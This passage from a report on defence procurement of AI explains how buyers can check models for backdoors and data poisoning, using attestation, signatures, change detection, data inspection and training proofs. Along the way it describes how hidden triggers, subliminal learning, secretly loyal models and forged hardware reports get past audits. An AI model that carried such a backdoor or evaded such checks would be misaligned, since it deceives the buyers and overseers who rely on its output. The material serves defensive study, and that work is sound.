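Alternatively, cleared inspectors from a third organisation could work on the vendor's site. Unlike a fixed program, they can follow up leads. If the scanner flags "road repairs" as a possible trigger, they can immediately try other wordings, look at the activations and ask to see the fine-tuning examples. The buyer gets their conclusions and reasons, though perhaps not the underlying data.

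The vendor's main worry here is what the inspectors will remember, especially if they might later work for a competitor. The buyer has to worry that the vendor, which still controls the machines, could show the inspectors a clean copy or give them too little time and computing power to finish. The army should choose and pay the inspectors itself, because a vendor that does so has influence over them.

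A third possibility is an interface that returns selected internal signals, such as activations or attention values. The buyer sends its own prompts and analyses the results on its own computers. This keeps the scanner secret, but the vendor can read the prompts and may work out what the buyer suspects.

The vendor's risk depends on which signals it shares. A single probe score per prompt reveals almost nothing. The method of Haselhorst and colleagues is riskier because it trains another model to imitate the suspect. For a model with 70 billion weights, 80 layers and 8,192 activations in each layer, 10,000 prompts would produce about 6.6 billion numbers, nearly a tenth as many as there are weights. A vendor could reasonably refuse to send those and offer to run the comparison itself.

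A dishonest vendor could also calculate the signals from a clean model while the army uses a backdoored one. The buyer can compare the interface's answers with the deployed model's, but a backdoored model gives the same answers as a clean one on almost every prompt.

The last arrangement uses a protected enclave, a part of a computer that keeps its contents hidden even from the machine's operator. The vendor loads the weights, the buyer loads the scanner, and only the agreed results come out. In principle, the buyer can run every method in the table this way. Because the vendor never sees the scanner, it can't train a model to evade that particular version.

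The same secrecy prevents the vendor from checking whether the scanner's results contain hidden pieces of the model. Strictly limiting the size of the results removes most of this risk. A 70-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per weight takes up 140 gigabytes, so if each scan may return only 10 kilobytes, stealing the whole model would take 14 million scans. But a small report also gives the buyer less to investigate, and a flaw in the enclave's design could expose both the weights and the scanner.

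A dishonest vendor could still load a clean model into the enclave, so the buyer also needs hardware evidence of which model the enclave scanned. For methods that compare two models, the vendor could supply a reference model that contains the same backdoor, so the buyer should get the reference from someone else where it can.

None of these scans covers the software around the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes how an attacker can leave a dormant instruction in an agent's memory, a plugin or a stored document, where an unmodified model will later read it. An army that buys a contractor's product would have to inspect the memory, plugins and documents separately.

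The security objection is much weaker when the vendor has already delivered the model to a classified government network, as Anthropic does. The government or its cloud provider then guards the machines that hold the weights, and a scan on those machines need not create another copy. If the licence forbids inspection, the army could negotiate an exception that allows an agreed scanner and limits what it may report.

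## Proving that the deployed model is the one that was tested

The army's month of testing covers one version of the report summariser, but other people often decide which version handles the next request. The vendor may release an update, the company that runs the servers may switch to a cheaper model, or an intruder may replace the file with a doctored copy. The name on the officer's screen could stay the same in each case.

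Commercial services have had faults of this kind. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) cites infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's answers in 2025 and went undetected for weeks. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to one Claude model.

### Hashes, signatures and build records

The first step is to identify the tested version by its hash, a short code computed from the model file. SHA-256, a common hash function, reduces the 140 gigabytes of a 70-billion-parameter model to 64 characters. Changing a single weight produces a completely different code, and nobody has published a practical way to build a second file with the same code. The code reveals practically nothing about the weights, so a vendor can share it without disclosing the model.

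An intruder who can replace the weights on a server can often replace the hash listed beside them, so the vendor should also sign the hash. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common signing format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. The vendor's program hashes every file in the delivery, puts the hashes in a list called a manifest, and signs the list. The manifest can cover the weights, the configuration files and the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. Covering more than the weights is useful because an attacker could change how the model processes a report without touching them.

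NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) adds that Google's Kaggle, which also distributes models, has integrated the format. A buyer of a closed model would probably have to ask for a signed manifest in the contract.

A valid signature doesn't prove that the version is the right one. An intruder could reinstall an old version with a known weakness, and its signature would still be valid. A dishonest vendor could sign a special version for one customer. The remedy is an append-only log of versions, where each entry contains a hash of the earlier ones so that none can be removed. If the army accepts only versions in the log, a special version has to appear there. Sigstore, one of the signing systems that the OpenSSF format supports, keeps a public log like this,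 and a defence ministry could run a private one.

The army also needs to know about the program that loads the weights and passes requests to them. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies records of how a producer built software. At Build Level 1, the producer supplies such a record, which mainly helps to prevent mistakes. At Level 2, a hosted build service signs the record, which gives weak protection against tampering. At Level 3, the service is also hardened, which makes the protection strong. The current version, 1.2, has separate levels for the history of the source code.

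A vendor could treat a training run as a software build and record the base model, data and training code as its inputs. A buyer can sometimes check an ordinary build by repeating it, but nobody will repeat a frontier training run to check a record. Even if someone did, the resulting weights would rarely match the originals exactly.

### A report from the processor

Signatures and logs identify the approved file, but they don't show which file a remote machine has loaded. Confidential computing, the technology behind protected enclaves, can provide that evidence. A processor with this feature uses encrypted memory to run a virtual machine, which is a complete computer simulated in software. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that NVIDIA's version extends the protection to the GPU, the chip that does most of a model's calculations, and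 to the links between chips.

The buyer obtains the evidence through remote attestation:

1. The buyer's software sends a random number that it has never used before, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
2. The processor has already hashed the software in the virtual machine when it started. That software hashes the weights as it loads them and adds the result to the report.
3. The processor signs the hashes and the random number with a key that its manufacturer vouches for. The GPU signs a second report, on its own firmware and settings.
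4. The buyer checks the signatures and compares the hashes with the approved ones.

The hardware relies on a loading program to hash the weights. A dishonest program could report the hash of one model and load another, so the buyer has to know exactly which program is running and what its source code does, which is why the build records matter.

*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system for language models, built on Intel processors and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The system can produce signed evidence about fine-tuning and individual chat sessions, so a buyer could tie a particular answer to a particular model. It added less than 11% to the running time of common operations.

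*The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) found that confidential computing on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs left calculations running at almost full speed but reduced the work a language model service could handle by 13% to 27%. The delay came from moving data between the main processor and the GPU, and changing one setting recovered 57% of the loss in one workload. Most of these figures come from single runs. Large models have a more serious problem because they need several GPUs. Attestation reports don't yet cover the software that controls the switches between those GPUs, and the machine's operator runs that software.

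### A worked example

Suppose the army tests version A of the summariser on the vendor's protected servers. During the tests, it requests a hardware report and records the hash of the weights from it. It shouldn't accept the hash by email from the vendor, because a dishonest vendor could let the army test a clean model and then send the hash of a backdoored one. Every later check would then pass with the backdoored model running.

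At the start of each session, the army's software requests a new report and checks the signatures, the random number, the loading program and the hash. It sends intelligence reports only if all four are correct. The table assumes that the protected hardware works as designed.

| Event after the tests | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| The vendor replaces A with an update | Hash differs; session refused |
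| An intruder alters weights in storage or in transit | Hash differs; session refused |
| The host puts back an older signed version | Hash differs; session refused |
| Someone uses the trigger of a backdoor that A already had | Everything matches |
| The contractor changes the system prompt | Everything matches, unless the hash covers the prompt |
| An enemy plants a document in the database the model searches | Everything matches |
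| The contractor's software sends some reports to another model | Everything matches, unless each answer carries its own evidence |

The check guarantees that the army gets version A, including any backdoor in it. If the phrase "seasonal road repairs" made the tested summariser leave out a brigade, the deployed summariser will do the same and still pass the check.

Changing the system prompt, which holds the model's standing instructions, is a realistic way to get around the check because it leaves the weights and their hash unchanged. According to Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, rogue employees or bad updates changed the system prompt of Grok on the social network X in three incidents in 2025. A vendor can add a fixed prompt to the manifest. A database that changes every day is harder to cover, because nobody can approve each new hash without knowing what the database contains. The army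 can at least record each day's hash and keep a copy of the database, so that investigators can later reconstruct what the model read.

The weights can also change after loading. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes flipping bits in a GPU's memory by repeatedly accessing nearby memory cells, and using this to tamper with models that were already running. A hash calculated at loading would not reveal the change. The paper reports the complete attack on only one GPU.

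### Forged hardware reports

Researchers have repeatedly broken the protected hardware. In the TEE.fail attack, reported by SecurityWeek, an attacker with physical access places a device between the processor and its memory and extracts the secret keys that sign the reports. The attacker can then run an AI model without protection and still produce reports that look genuine, including for NVIDIA GPUs. Intel (2025) responded that its technology is not meant to stop physical attacks of this type.

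In *DDRop* (September 2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues presented a cheap device that someone can install in minutes. It makes the computer lose some of what it writes to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. On Intel machines, they used it to forge reports.

Other attacks need only software. Tom's Hardware reported that Fabricked, which ETH Zurich researchers disclosed in April 2026, lets a malicious cloud host read and change protected memory on AMD processors and forge reports, with a 100% success rate. *Mior* (2026), published in September, achieved the same result on AMD processors by a different method.

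A genuine report can also come from the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research in which a client verified a legitimate server but then sent its encrypted data to a malicious one. The researchers tried seven ways to tie the report to the connection, and none prevented this.

Most of these attacks require the kind of access that whoever runs the machines has. A hardware report is therefore good evidence that an intruder hasn't swapped a file, but much weaker evidence when the host itself is malicious. Many vendors still depend on confidential computing. *TDXRay* (2026), another attack on Intel's version, was disclosed to companies that publicly rely on it to keep users' requests private, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

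If the model instead runs on a government network, the army, or a cloud provider it trusts, can hash the delivered file directly, even if the vendor has encrypted it. A break in the hardware's security would then mainly threaten the vendor, because the army could read the model's weights.

### Watching for silent changes from outside

A buyer whose vendor offers no hardware report can still look for changes in the model's answers. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output, together with the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. The probabilities vary slightly even when nobody has changed the model, partly because other users' requests share the hardware. The method therefore compares averages:

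S = average over tokens of | mean log-probability before − mean log-probability now |

A program then pools the old and new samples, splits them at random many times and recalculates S for each split. If the S for the original old and new samples is larger than nearly all the others, the model has probably changed.

This method achieved a ROC-AUC of 0.915 on 290 altered versions of five open models with up to 8 billion parameters, using ten samples from before each change and ten from after. Repeating a set of 100 algebra questions achieved 0.878, and an older method that compares longer answers achieved 0.670. At a commercial model's prices, an hourly check would cost 14 cents a year with this method, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with the older method.

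The new method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. This is promising for detecting backdoors, because an insider who plants one by fine-tuning usually shifts most of the weights a little, which may also shift the model's answer to the prompt "x". The tester would not need to know the trigger. But the experiments used ordinary fine-tuning data, and all the methods performed poorly on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the model far less. An attacker could also train the model to keep its usual answers.

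Only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through the gateway OpenRouter returned token probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues developed B3IT, a method that needs only the model's text output. It uses prompts on which two tokens are almost tied for first place, so the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other, even with the randomness setting at zero. A tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, and one of the two answers stops appearing.

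The tester tries random prompts three times each and keeps those that produce different answers. The tester then collects 50 reference answers to each of five such prompts, and each later check takes three answers per prompt, or 15 queries. If each prompt has two equally likely answers, an unchanged model will give three identical answers to one prompt a quarter of the time, but will do so on all five prompts only about once in 1,000 checks.

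On nine open models with up to 9 billion parameters, B3IT achieved a ROC-AUC of 0.9, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The best competing text-only method achieved 0.88 and cost $67 a year. B3IT found suitable prompts on 78% of 131 commercial services. It couldn't work on two others because they hid the first part of the model's output.

Frequent checks need a very low false-alarm rate. At 1%, an hourly check would raise about 88 false alarms a year. In a 23-day trial on 53 services, the researchers therefore counted only changes that persisted for at least four days, and found eight. The hosting company Together AI had announced one of them, in which it replaced a Mistral model with an entirely different one. Waiting four days removes most false alarms, but by then a summariser may have processed thousands of reports.

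Probability tracking found 37 suspected changes across 189 services over more than four months. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues asked several companies about earlier suspected changes. Two said they couldn't share details, and two didn't reply. The method can't distinguish a change of model from a change of GPU type, so an alarm is a reason to ask the vendor what changed and to rerun the acceptance tests.

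A dishonest host can recognise a one-letter prompt and answer it with the tested model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) also considers hosts that mix answers from the tested model and a substitute to hide the difference. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) recommends prompts that look like ordinary traffic. An army can resubmit old reports, which gives it plenty of such prompts.

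*API-TAIL* (2026) addresses the mixing problem. The tester sends 200 prompts, then uses a copy of the claimed model to calculate how surprising each answer is:

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

An honest host may use unusual settings that make the whole batch look odd, so the method first adjusts for these. It then counts the answers that still have a z-score above 3. Too many such answers suggest that another model generated part of the batch.

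On 26 honest services, *API-TAIL* never had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. When a different model wrote 10% of the answers, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Two older tests never detected it in the settings where the researchers compared them. But *API-TAIL* also detected nothing in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model from the developer's own platform. This failure matters because an insider would serve a slightly altered version of the approved model.

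The tester also needs the claimed model's weights. An army could use the test on a contractor's product that supposedly runs a particular open model, but it would need the vendor's help if the claimed model were closed. If a host switched to another model only for reports about one region, any of these tests might fail to detect it unless the test prompts included such reports.

### The AI bill of materials

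Suppose someone discovers that a popular base model has a backdoor. An army with hundreds of AI products then needs to know which of them contain it, and an AI bill of materials is supposed to answer that. Congress's explanatory statement on the 2026 defence authorisation act indicated that policies on software bills of materials should also apply to military AI "where feasible". Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper by a US Navy lieutenant, proposes seven parts:

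| Part | What it records |
|---|---|
| Model card | Design, origin, performance and known biases |
| Data card | Origin, coverage, labelling and gaps of the training and test data |
| Training history | Settings, computers and intermediate versions |
| Pre-trained components | Every base model or set of outside weights, with its origin and licence |
| Software list | Libraries and other programs the model depends on |
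| Security tests | Results of deliberate attacks by testers |
| Rights | What the government may do with each component |

With these records, the army could search for the base model's name and hash and list the affected products within minutes, instead of asking every contractor, some of whom might not know whether their products use the model. The same search works for a poisoned dataset only if the record identifies the exact copy. An entry like "Public web text, 2025" would match nearly every product, and a list of image addresses isn't enough because the images at those addresses can change.

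The bill doesn't detect anything itself, and it depends on accurate entries. A contractor that built on a banned model could name a different one, and a signature on the bill would prove only who made the statement. An honest contractor may also copy a false entry from its own supplier. Proving that a vendor trained on the data it lists is a separate, harder problem. *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025) warns that access controls and encryption don't adequately deal with poisoned data or backdoors, and advises organisations to check their suppliers' security practices as well.

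### Testing again after every update

Any update changes the hash, so a strict check blocks the updated model until the army approves it. In January 2026 the US Secretary of War made it a main criterion for buying AI that the department can deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Courtney reports that authorising software for military networks routinely takes three to six months. If a vendor released a new model every month and each took that long to approve, the army would always be using one several versions old.

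Computing costs are not the main obstacle. A two-round search for secret loyalties, with 216,000 simulated audits at a dollar each, would cost about $2.6 million a year if an army repeated it monthly. The army would also need people each month to read the suspicious transcripts and decide what to do about them. The US Army would need separate approval for equipment in the field, because approval for its office network doesn't carry over.

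Courtney proposes matching the effort to the risk. Low-risk tools would get an automated check within 72 hours, and tools that support missions would get a 15-day review if another service has already certified them. Weapons and targeting systems would go through the full process. The report summariser could fall into either of the first two groups depending on how it is labelled, because Courtney puts document summarisation in the 72-hour group and aids to intelligence analysis in the 15-day group. Standard benchmarks and security scans would be very unlikely to reveal that the summariser hides one brigade.

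Updates give a vendor an opportunity to change a model it has already delivered, a risk that judges in the Anthropic cases assessed differently. Refusing updates isn't safe either, because an old version keeps its known weaknesses. A sensible compromise is to keep the approved version running while testers compare it with the new one on the same reports, spending most of their time on the answers that differ. A large change in what the vendor calls a minor fix would be a good reason to delay the update.

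## Disclosing and verifying the training data

An AI bill of materials can list a dataset without showing whether someone poisoned it, or even whether the vendor trained on it. To find out, an army has to learn more about the data, which vendors often guard as closely as the weights. The table compares four things the army could ask for.

| What the vendor provides | What the buyer can check | What the buyer must still take on trust |
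|---|---|---|
| A published summary | The main datasets and websites | That the summary is accurate, and everything it leaves out |
| A confidential list of every source | Whether a source the buyer already suspects is on the list | That the list is complete, and what the files contain |
| The data itself | Whether the files contain visible poison | That the vendor trained this model on these files and no others |
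| Cryptographic evidence | That the declared data produced this model | That the data are clean |

The army needs to inspect the training data and also obtain cryptographic evidence that the model was trained on it, because a dishonest vendor could show inspectors a clean dataset that it never used. With only the cryptographic evidence, the army would know exactly which files produced the report summariser, but not whether some of them trained it to leave a brigade out of its summaries.

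### What the law makes vendors publish

The European Union's AI Act requires vendors that put general-purpose models on the EU market to publish a summary of their training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning. The vendor has to name its large public datasets and list the top 10% of the websites it collected from, ranked by amount of content. It gives the amount of text only as under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. For data licensed from rights holders, it only has to state that it used such data and whether the data was text, images or something else.

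A summary that follows these rules can still fail to identify the source of poisoned data. A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type. A vendor that used 10 trillion tokens of public text could therefore leave a dataset of almost 300 billion tokens unnamed and describe it only in general terms. That is about 700,000 times as much text as the 250 poisoned documents that were enough in Souly and colleagues' experiment. If the vendor took its pages from a ready-made archive such as Common Crawl, the summary names the archive but not the sites in it.

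Two other entries are more useful to an army. A vendor that trained on text generated by another company's model must name that model if it is on the market. A vendor that modified an existing general-purpose model must name the original if the changes were large enough to make the vendor legally a model provider. This could reveal a foreign base model inside a domestic product.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. On 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the duty to publish these summaries, and it sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office can fine a company up to 3% of its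 worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it doesn't check whether a vendor used a particular document, so it may not notice a false entry.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, also requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. They must state the period in which they collected each dataset, when they first used it, and whether they used AI-generated data. If an army knows when an attacker took over a website, those dates could help it judge which datasets might be poisoned. But Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* notes that the law specifies no penalties and that nobody knows which agency will enforce it.

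AB 2013 exempts systems developed for national security, military or defence purposes and available only to a federal agency. The EU's AI Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A vendor that fine-tunes a public chatbot for an army may therefore have to publish a summary of the training data for the public version but not for the fine-tuning. An insider or contractor would have the best chance to target that army during the fine-tuning.

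Neither law requires enough detail for a defence buyer to find poisoned data. The summaries can help a buyer reject a vendor whose base model or data suppliers it distrusts, but the EU's list of websites may help attackers more than buyers, because attackers can use it to see which sites a vendor collects from.

### A confidential list of sources

A military buyer can negotiate for more disclosure than the public gets. Under a confidentiality agreement, the vendor could list every data source and, for each file, the supplier, the hash, the collection date and the accounts that labelled it.

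If an intelligence service learns that an enemy bought 40 expired web domains in March, the army can check the vendor's list of training data for anything downloaded from those domains after March, and see which models the vendor trained on it. The army should ask for the whole list and search it privately, because asking about the 40 domains would reveal what the intelligence service knows. The European Commission recommends a weaker arrangement for the public, in which vendors voluntarily answer questions from rights holders and others about whether they used content from a particular site.

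A source list is most useful after someone has discovered an attack. Before that, a poisoned page on an ordinary website is one entry among millions. A dishonest vendor can also leave a source off the list, and the army would have no way of noticing.

### Reading the data

If the vendor opens the training data to inspection, another AI model can do most of the reading. Lamerton and Roger tested this in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* on the training data for their models, which were secretly loyal to a politician. They mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones in three different proportions and drew 100 transcripts at random from each mix. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how concerning each transcript was as training data, from 1 to 5. Its instructions did not mention loyalty or the politician.

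| Poisoned share of the mix | Transcripts rated 5 | Of those, actually poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

This result is much better than that of the audits of the finished models, but the counts are very small. With 5 of 7 alarms correct, the true share could be anywhere from about 29% to 96%, and with 1 of 3 it could be almost anything.

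Lamerton and Roger did not report how many poisoned transcripts got lower ratings. The three samples should have contained about 22 poisoned transcripts in total, and the monitor gave its top score to 9, so it probably missed more than half. Those misses matter little when several per cent of the data are poisoned, because one alarm is enough to start an investigation. The poison was easy to recognise, since it showed an assistant encouraging people to commit harmful acts. A poisoned example for the summariser would be harder to recognise, because it would show a competent summary with one sentence missing.

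Pretraining data pose a different problem, because the poison can be so rare. Take a collection of one billion documents that contains 250 poisoned ones, or one in 4 million. The chance that a random sample of n documents includes at least one of them is

P = 1 − (1 − 250 ÷ 1,000,000,000)^n

| Documents in the sample | Chance of including a poisoned one |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.25% |
| 100,000 | 2.5% |
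| 1 million | 22% |
| 12 million | 95% |

Reading 12 million documents at one minute each would take about 100 people a full year, and they would still have to recognise the poisoned document.

An AI monitor could read all billion documents for $1 million, at a tenth of a cent each. A defence ministry can afford that, but the false alarms would overwhelm it. In each of Lamerton and Roger's samples, the monitor gave the top score to two harmless transcripts, a false-alarm rate of about 2%. At the same rates, it would flag around 20 million harmless documents and 100 poisoned ones, so only one alarm in 200,000 would be correct. The rates for web pages would differ from those for chat transcripts, but even a monitor with a thousandth of the false alarms would flag 200 harmless documents for every poisoned one.

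Fine-tuning data are far easier to inspect. If 250 of 100,000 examples are poisoned, a random sample of 1,200 has a 95% chance of including at least one. An army with limited time should therefore start with the fine-tuning data.

Inspectors can also search all the data for documents that mention the brigade, or for odd phrases that recur in otherwise unrelated documents, as a planted trigger phrase usually would. "Seasonal road repairs" would be hard to spot this way in a web archive, where many local councils use such phrases, but much easier in a set of intelligence summaries.

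### Poison that looks harmless

Inspection assumes that bad training examples look bad. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues showed that they need not, by demonstrating what they called subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's traits from text that has nothing to do with those traits. *Mechanist* (2026) describes the standard experiment:

1. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, by fine-tuning it or by instructing it in the prompt.
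2. The teacher writes answers to prompts unrelated to the trait.
3. The researchers discard any answers with a possible link to the trait.
4. They fine-tune a "student", which starts from the same base model as the teacher, on the remaining answers.
5. They test whether the student has acquired the trait.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports eight new versions of the experiment, each with 10,000 training examples. The researchers filtered the examples with fixed rules and then with GPT-4.1, but the preference for an animal still passed to the student model in all eight.

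*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) describes a test in which a teacher model only paraphrased ordinary sentences. Training student models on the paraphrases raised their preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points when the original text was unrelated and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. The signal must therefore lie outside the meaning, perhaps in small choices between equally good words, and a human inspector who read every sentence would find nothing to object to.

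Data attribution, which estimates how much each training example influenced a model's behaviour, does not reliably find such examples, according to *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026).

The evidence for subliminal learning comes mainly from teachers and students built on the same model, and results for unrelated models are mixed. An attacker would therefore need to know, or guess, which base model the vendor will use. This is easy if the vendor builds on a popular public model, and easier still for an insider. Most of these experiments transmitted a preference for an animal, which is much simpler than a habit of hiding one brigade. However, Cloud and colleagues also transmitted broader misbehaviour.

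*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests tracking where training data came from and testing the model that wrote it. For a military buyer, this means asking which models produced the vendor's synthetic training text and, if possible, auditing them as it would the product. A backdoor in one of these models may be as hard to find as one in the product, but a bias towards a country or customer should show up in the paired tests described earlier.

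In December 2025 Betley and colleagues described another kind of attack that an inspector could miss, which they called an inductive backdoor. The model learns a hidden behaviour by generalising from many training examples that are each harmless on their own and don't display it. Suppose every training example for the summariser is an accurate summary that leaves out a few minor details, as any good summary does, but when a report mentions roadworks, those details always concern one side's forces. An inspector who judged the examples one at a time would pass them all. Finding the pattern would require comparing thousands of reports with and without roadworks, and thinking of that comparison is almost as hard as guessing the trigger.

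Draganov and colleagues likewise argued in February 2026, in *Phantom Transfer*, that examining only the data is not enough to defend against poisoning. Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that such methods might get past their own monitor entirely. An inspection that finds nothing is therefore good evidence that the data contains no crude poison, but only weak evidence that it hasn't been poisoned by an attacker who expected the inspection.

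### Checking the training run

Inspection is pointless if the vendor trained on something else. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a way to check, which they call proof-of-training-data. It requires the vendor to prepare before training begins:

1. The vendor computes a hash of every document, joins the hashes together, adds a random number of its choice and hashes the result. This produces a short code called the seed.
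2. Public programs turn the seed into the model's random starting weights and the order in which it will read the documents.
3. During training, the vendor saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals.
4. Afterwards, the vendor gives a verifier the data, the code, the settings and all the checkpoints.
5. The verifier recalculates the seed and confirms that the starting weights match it.
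6. The verifier tests whether each checkpoint remembers the documents the model had supposedly just read.
7. The verifier looks for checkpoints between which the weights moved unusually far, repeats the training between some of them, and compares the results.

As a formula, the first step is

seed = H( H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r )

where H is the hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the documents, r is the random number and ∘ means joining end to end. Changing one letter in one document changes the seed, and with it the whole reading order. A vendor that trained on bad data and later substituted a clean dataset would find that the clean data's seed called for a different order, which the checkpoints would not fit.

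The memory test works because a model briefly predicts text better just after training on it. The verifier calculates

memorisation of d = average loss on unseen documents − loss on d

where loss measures how badly the model predicts a document. If the vendor has told the truth, this number peaks at the checkpoint straight after the model read d. The verifier needs to test only 1% of the documents. Choi and colleagues put the cost of their new tests at 1.3% of the original training run, not counting any training that the verifier repeats.

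Tests of the method used GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and published models with up to 1 billion parameters. The method exposed a vendor that joined checkpoints from two different training runs and another that invented intermediate checkpoints. Another test simulated a vendor that secretly added data to one of the 18 stretches between checkpoints, either an extra 50% of the same kind of text or an extra 5% of computer code. The memory test missed both additions because a verifier can't test documents it doesn't know about. But the weights moved suspiciously far in that stretch, and repeating the training confirmed that something was wrong.

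A backdoor needs far less data than that. In the GPT-2 experiment, the model read 491,520 tokens at each training step and took 1,000 steps between checkpoints. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' study would fill less than one step, or under 0.1% of the training data between two checkpoints. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect small data additions, inserted backdoors, or small direct changes to the weights. A dishonest vendor could also hide the jump in the weights by leaving out as much declared data as it secretly added.

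The method could still catch a vendor that lied about a large part of its data, for example by concealing a whole collection of state propaganda. It doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the training data don't exist until the model produces them. The verifier also has to see the data and the weights, which most vendors refuse to allow. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust and giving the verifier only hashes.

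### Proofs that reveal neither the data nor the weights

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, a vendor could use one to prove that a particular dataset produced a particular model while keeping both secret:

1. The vendor publishes a commitment, or short fingerprint, of the data, the starting weights and the final weights. It can't change any of them afterwards without breaking the match.
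2. It rewrites the training calculations as equations in whole-number arithmetic.
3. It proves that the equations hold by answering random challenges. A claim about a sum of 2^n terms takes n rounds, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30. A vendor that cheated would almost certainly fail one of the checks.
4. The vendor combines the answers into a proof that the buyer can check quickly.

Unlike proof-of-training-data, this rules out even a few undeclared documents, because the proof covers every calculation. However, generating the proof is slow. Kaizen, an early system from 2024, took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image classifier. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) notes that the classifier had only 10 million parameters. The paper's alternative, in which a trusted auditor repeats the training, took six seconds for a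 comparable task, but the auditor has to see the data.

Proofs of training for language models have mostly covered LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves the base model fixed and trains a small addition to it. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, proved single steps of LoRA for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Each step covered one training example and took 122 to 249 seconds to prove, plus 156 to 554 seconds to compute the commitments. The buyer could check the proof in less than four seconds. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, estimate that proving such a step takes about 1,000 times as long as carrying it out.

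At the slowest of these speeds, proving one pass through 10,000 fine-tuning examples would take a GPU 29 days, or about 93 if every step also needed new commitments. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Xia et al., 2025) reports faster proofs, at 17 to 31 seconds per step. At 31 seconds each, 10,000 steps would take about three and a half days. A laptop checked the final proof in about 0.2 seconds. The paper doesn't give the model's size, so its speeds aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

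A contractor that fine-tunes a modest open model for an army might accept that much computation, but pretraining would require far more. The largest model in Souly and colleagues' study had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens. If each proof covered 2,048 tokens and took 249 seconds, one GPU would need about 1,000 years to prove that training run. The true figure would be higher, because pretraining changes all the weights and LoRA changes very few. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls proving a full training run prohibitively expensive for models of this type.

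Their own system proves a model's test results, which takes less computation. The vendor commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses test inputs, and the vendor proves how well the committed model did on them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the main calculations took 131 seconds to prove. The proof would stop a vendor from swapping in a better-behaved model for the test, but it proves nothing about the training data.

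A fine-tuning proof is most useful when the defence ministry has approved the data beforehand. *ZKPROV* (2025) describes a scheme in which an authority such as a hospital certifies a dataset, and the model's provider proves that it fine-tuned on that dataset. The ministry could be that authority. If the proof covers every fine-tuning step, an insider at the contractor can't slip in examples about the brigade. But the proof takes the base model as given, so a backdoor from pretraining would remain. Any poison that the ministry overlooked when it approved the data would also remain.

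The buyer may also be able to query training data that it is never allowed to read. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the vendor commits to its data and weights, proves that the training connects them, and later answers auditors' queries with further proofs. The buyer could ask how many training examples contain a given phrase and get an answer that the vendor can't falsify. It could check thousands of phrases this way, but it would learn about "seasonal road repairs" only if it checked that phrase.

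## What defence contracts and courts require of vendors

Few vendors will let an army scan their models or search their lists of data sources unless a contract or law requires it. US defence law now covers data poisoning and tampering, but it leaves most of the detailed duties to later rules and individual contracts. Two American courts have considered what the government may do about a vendor that might secretly alter a model, and they reached opposite results under different statutes.

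### What US buyers can demand now

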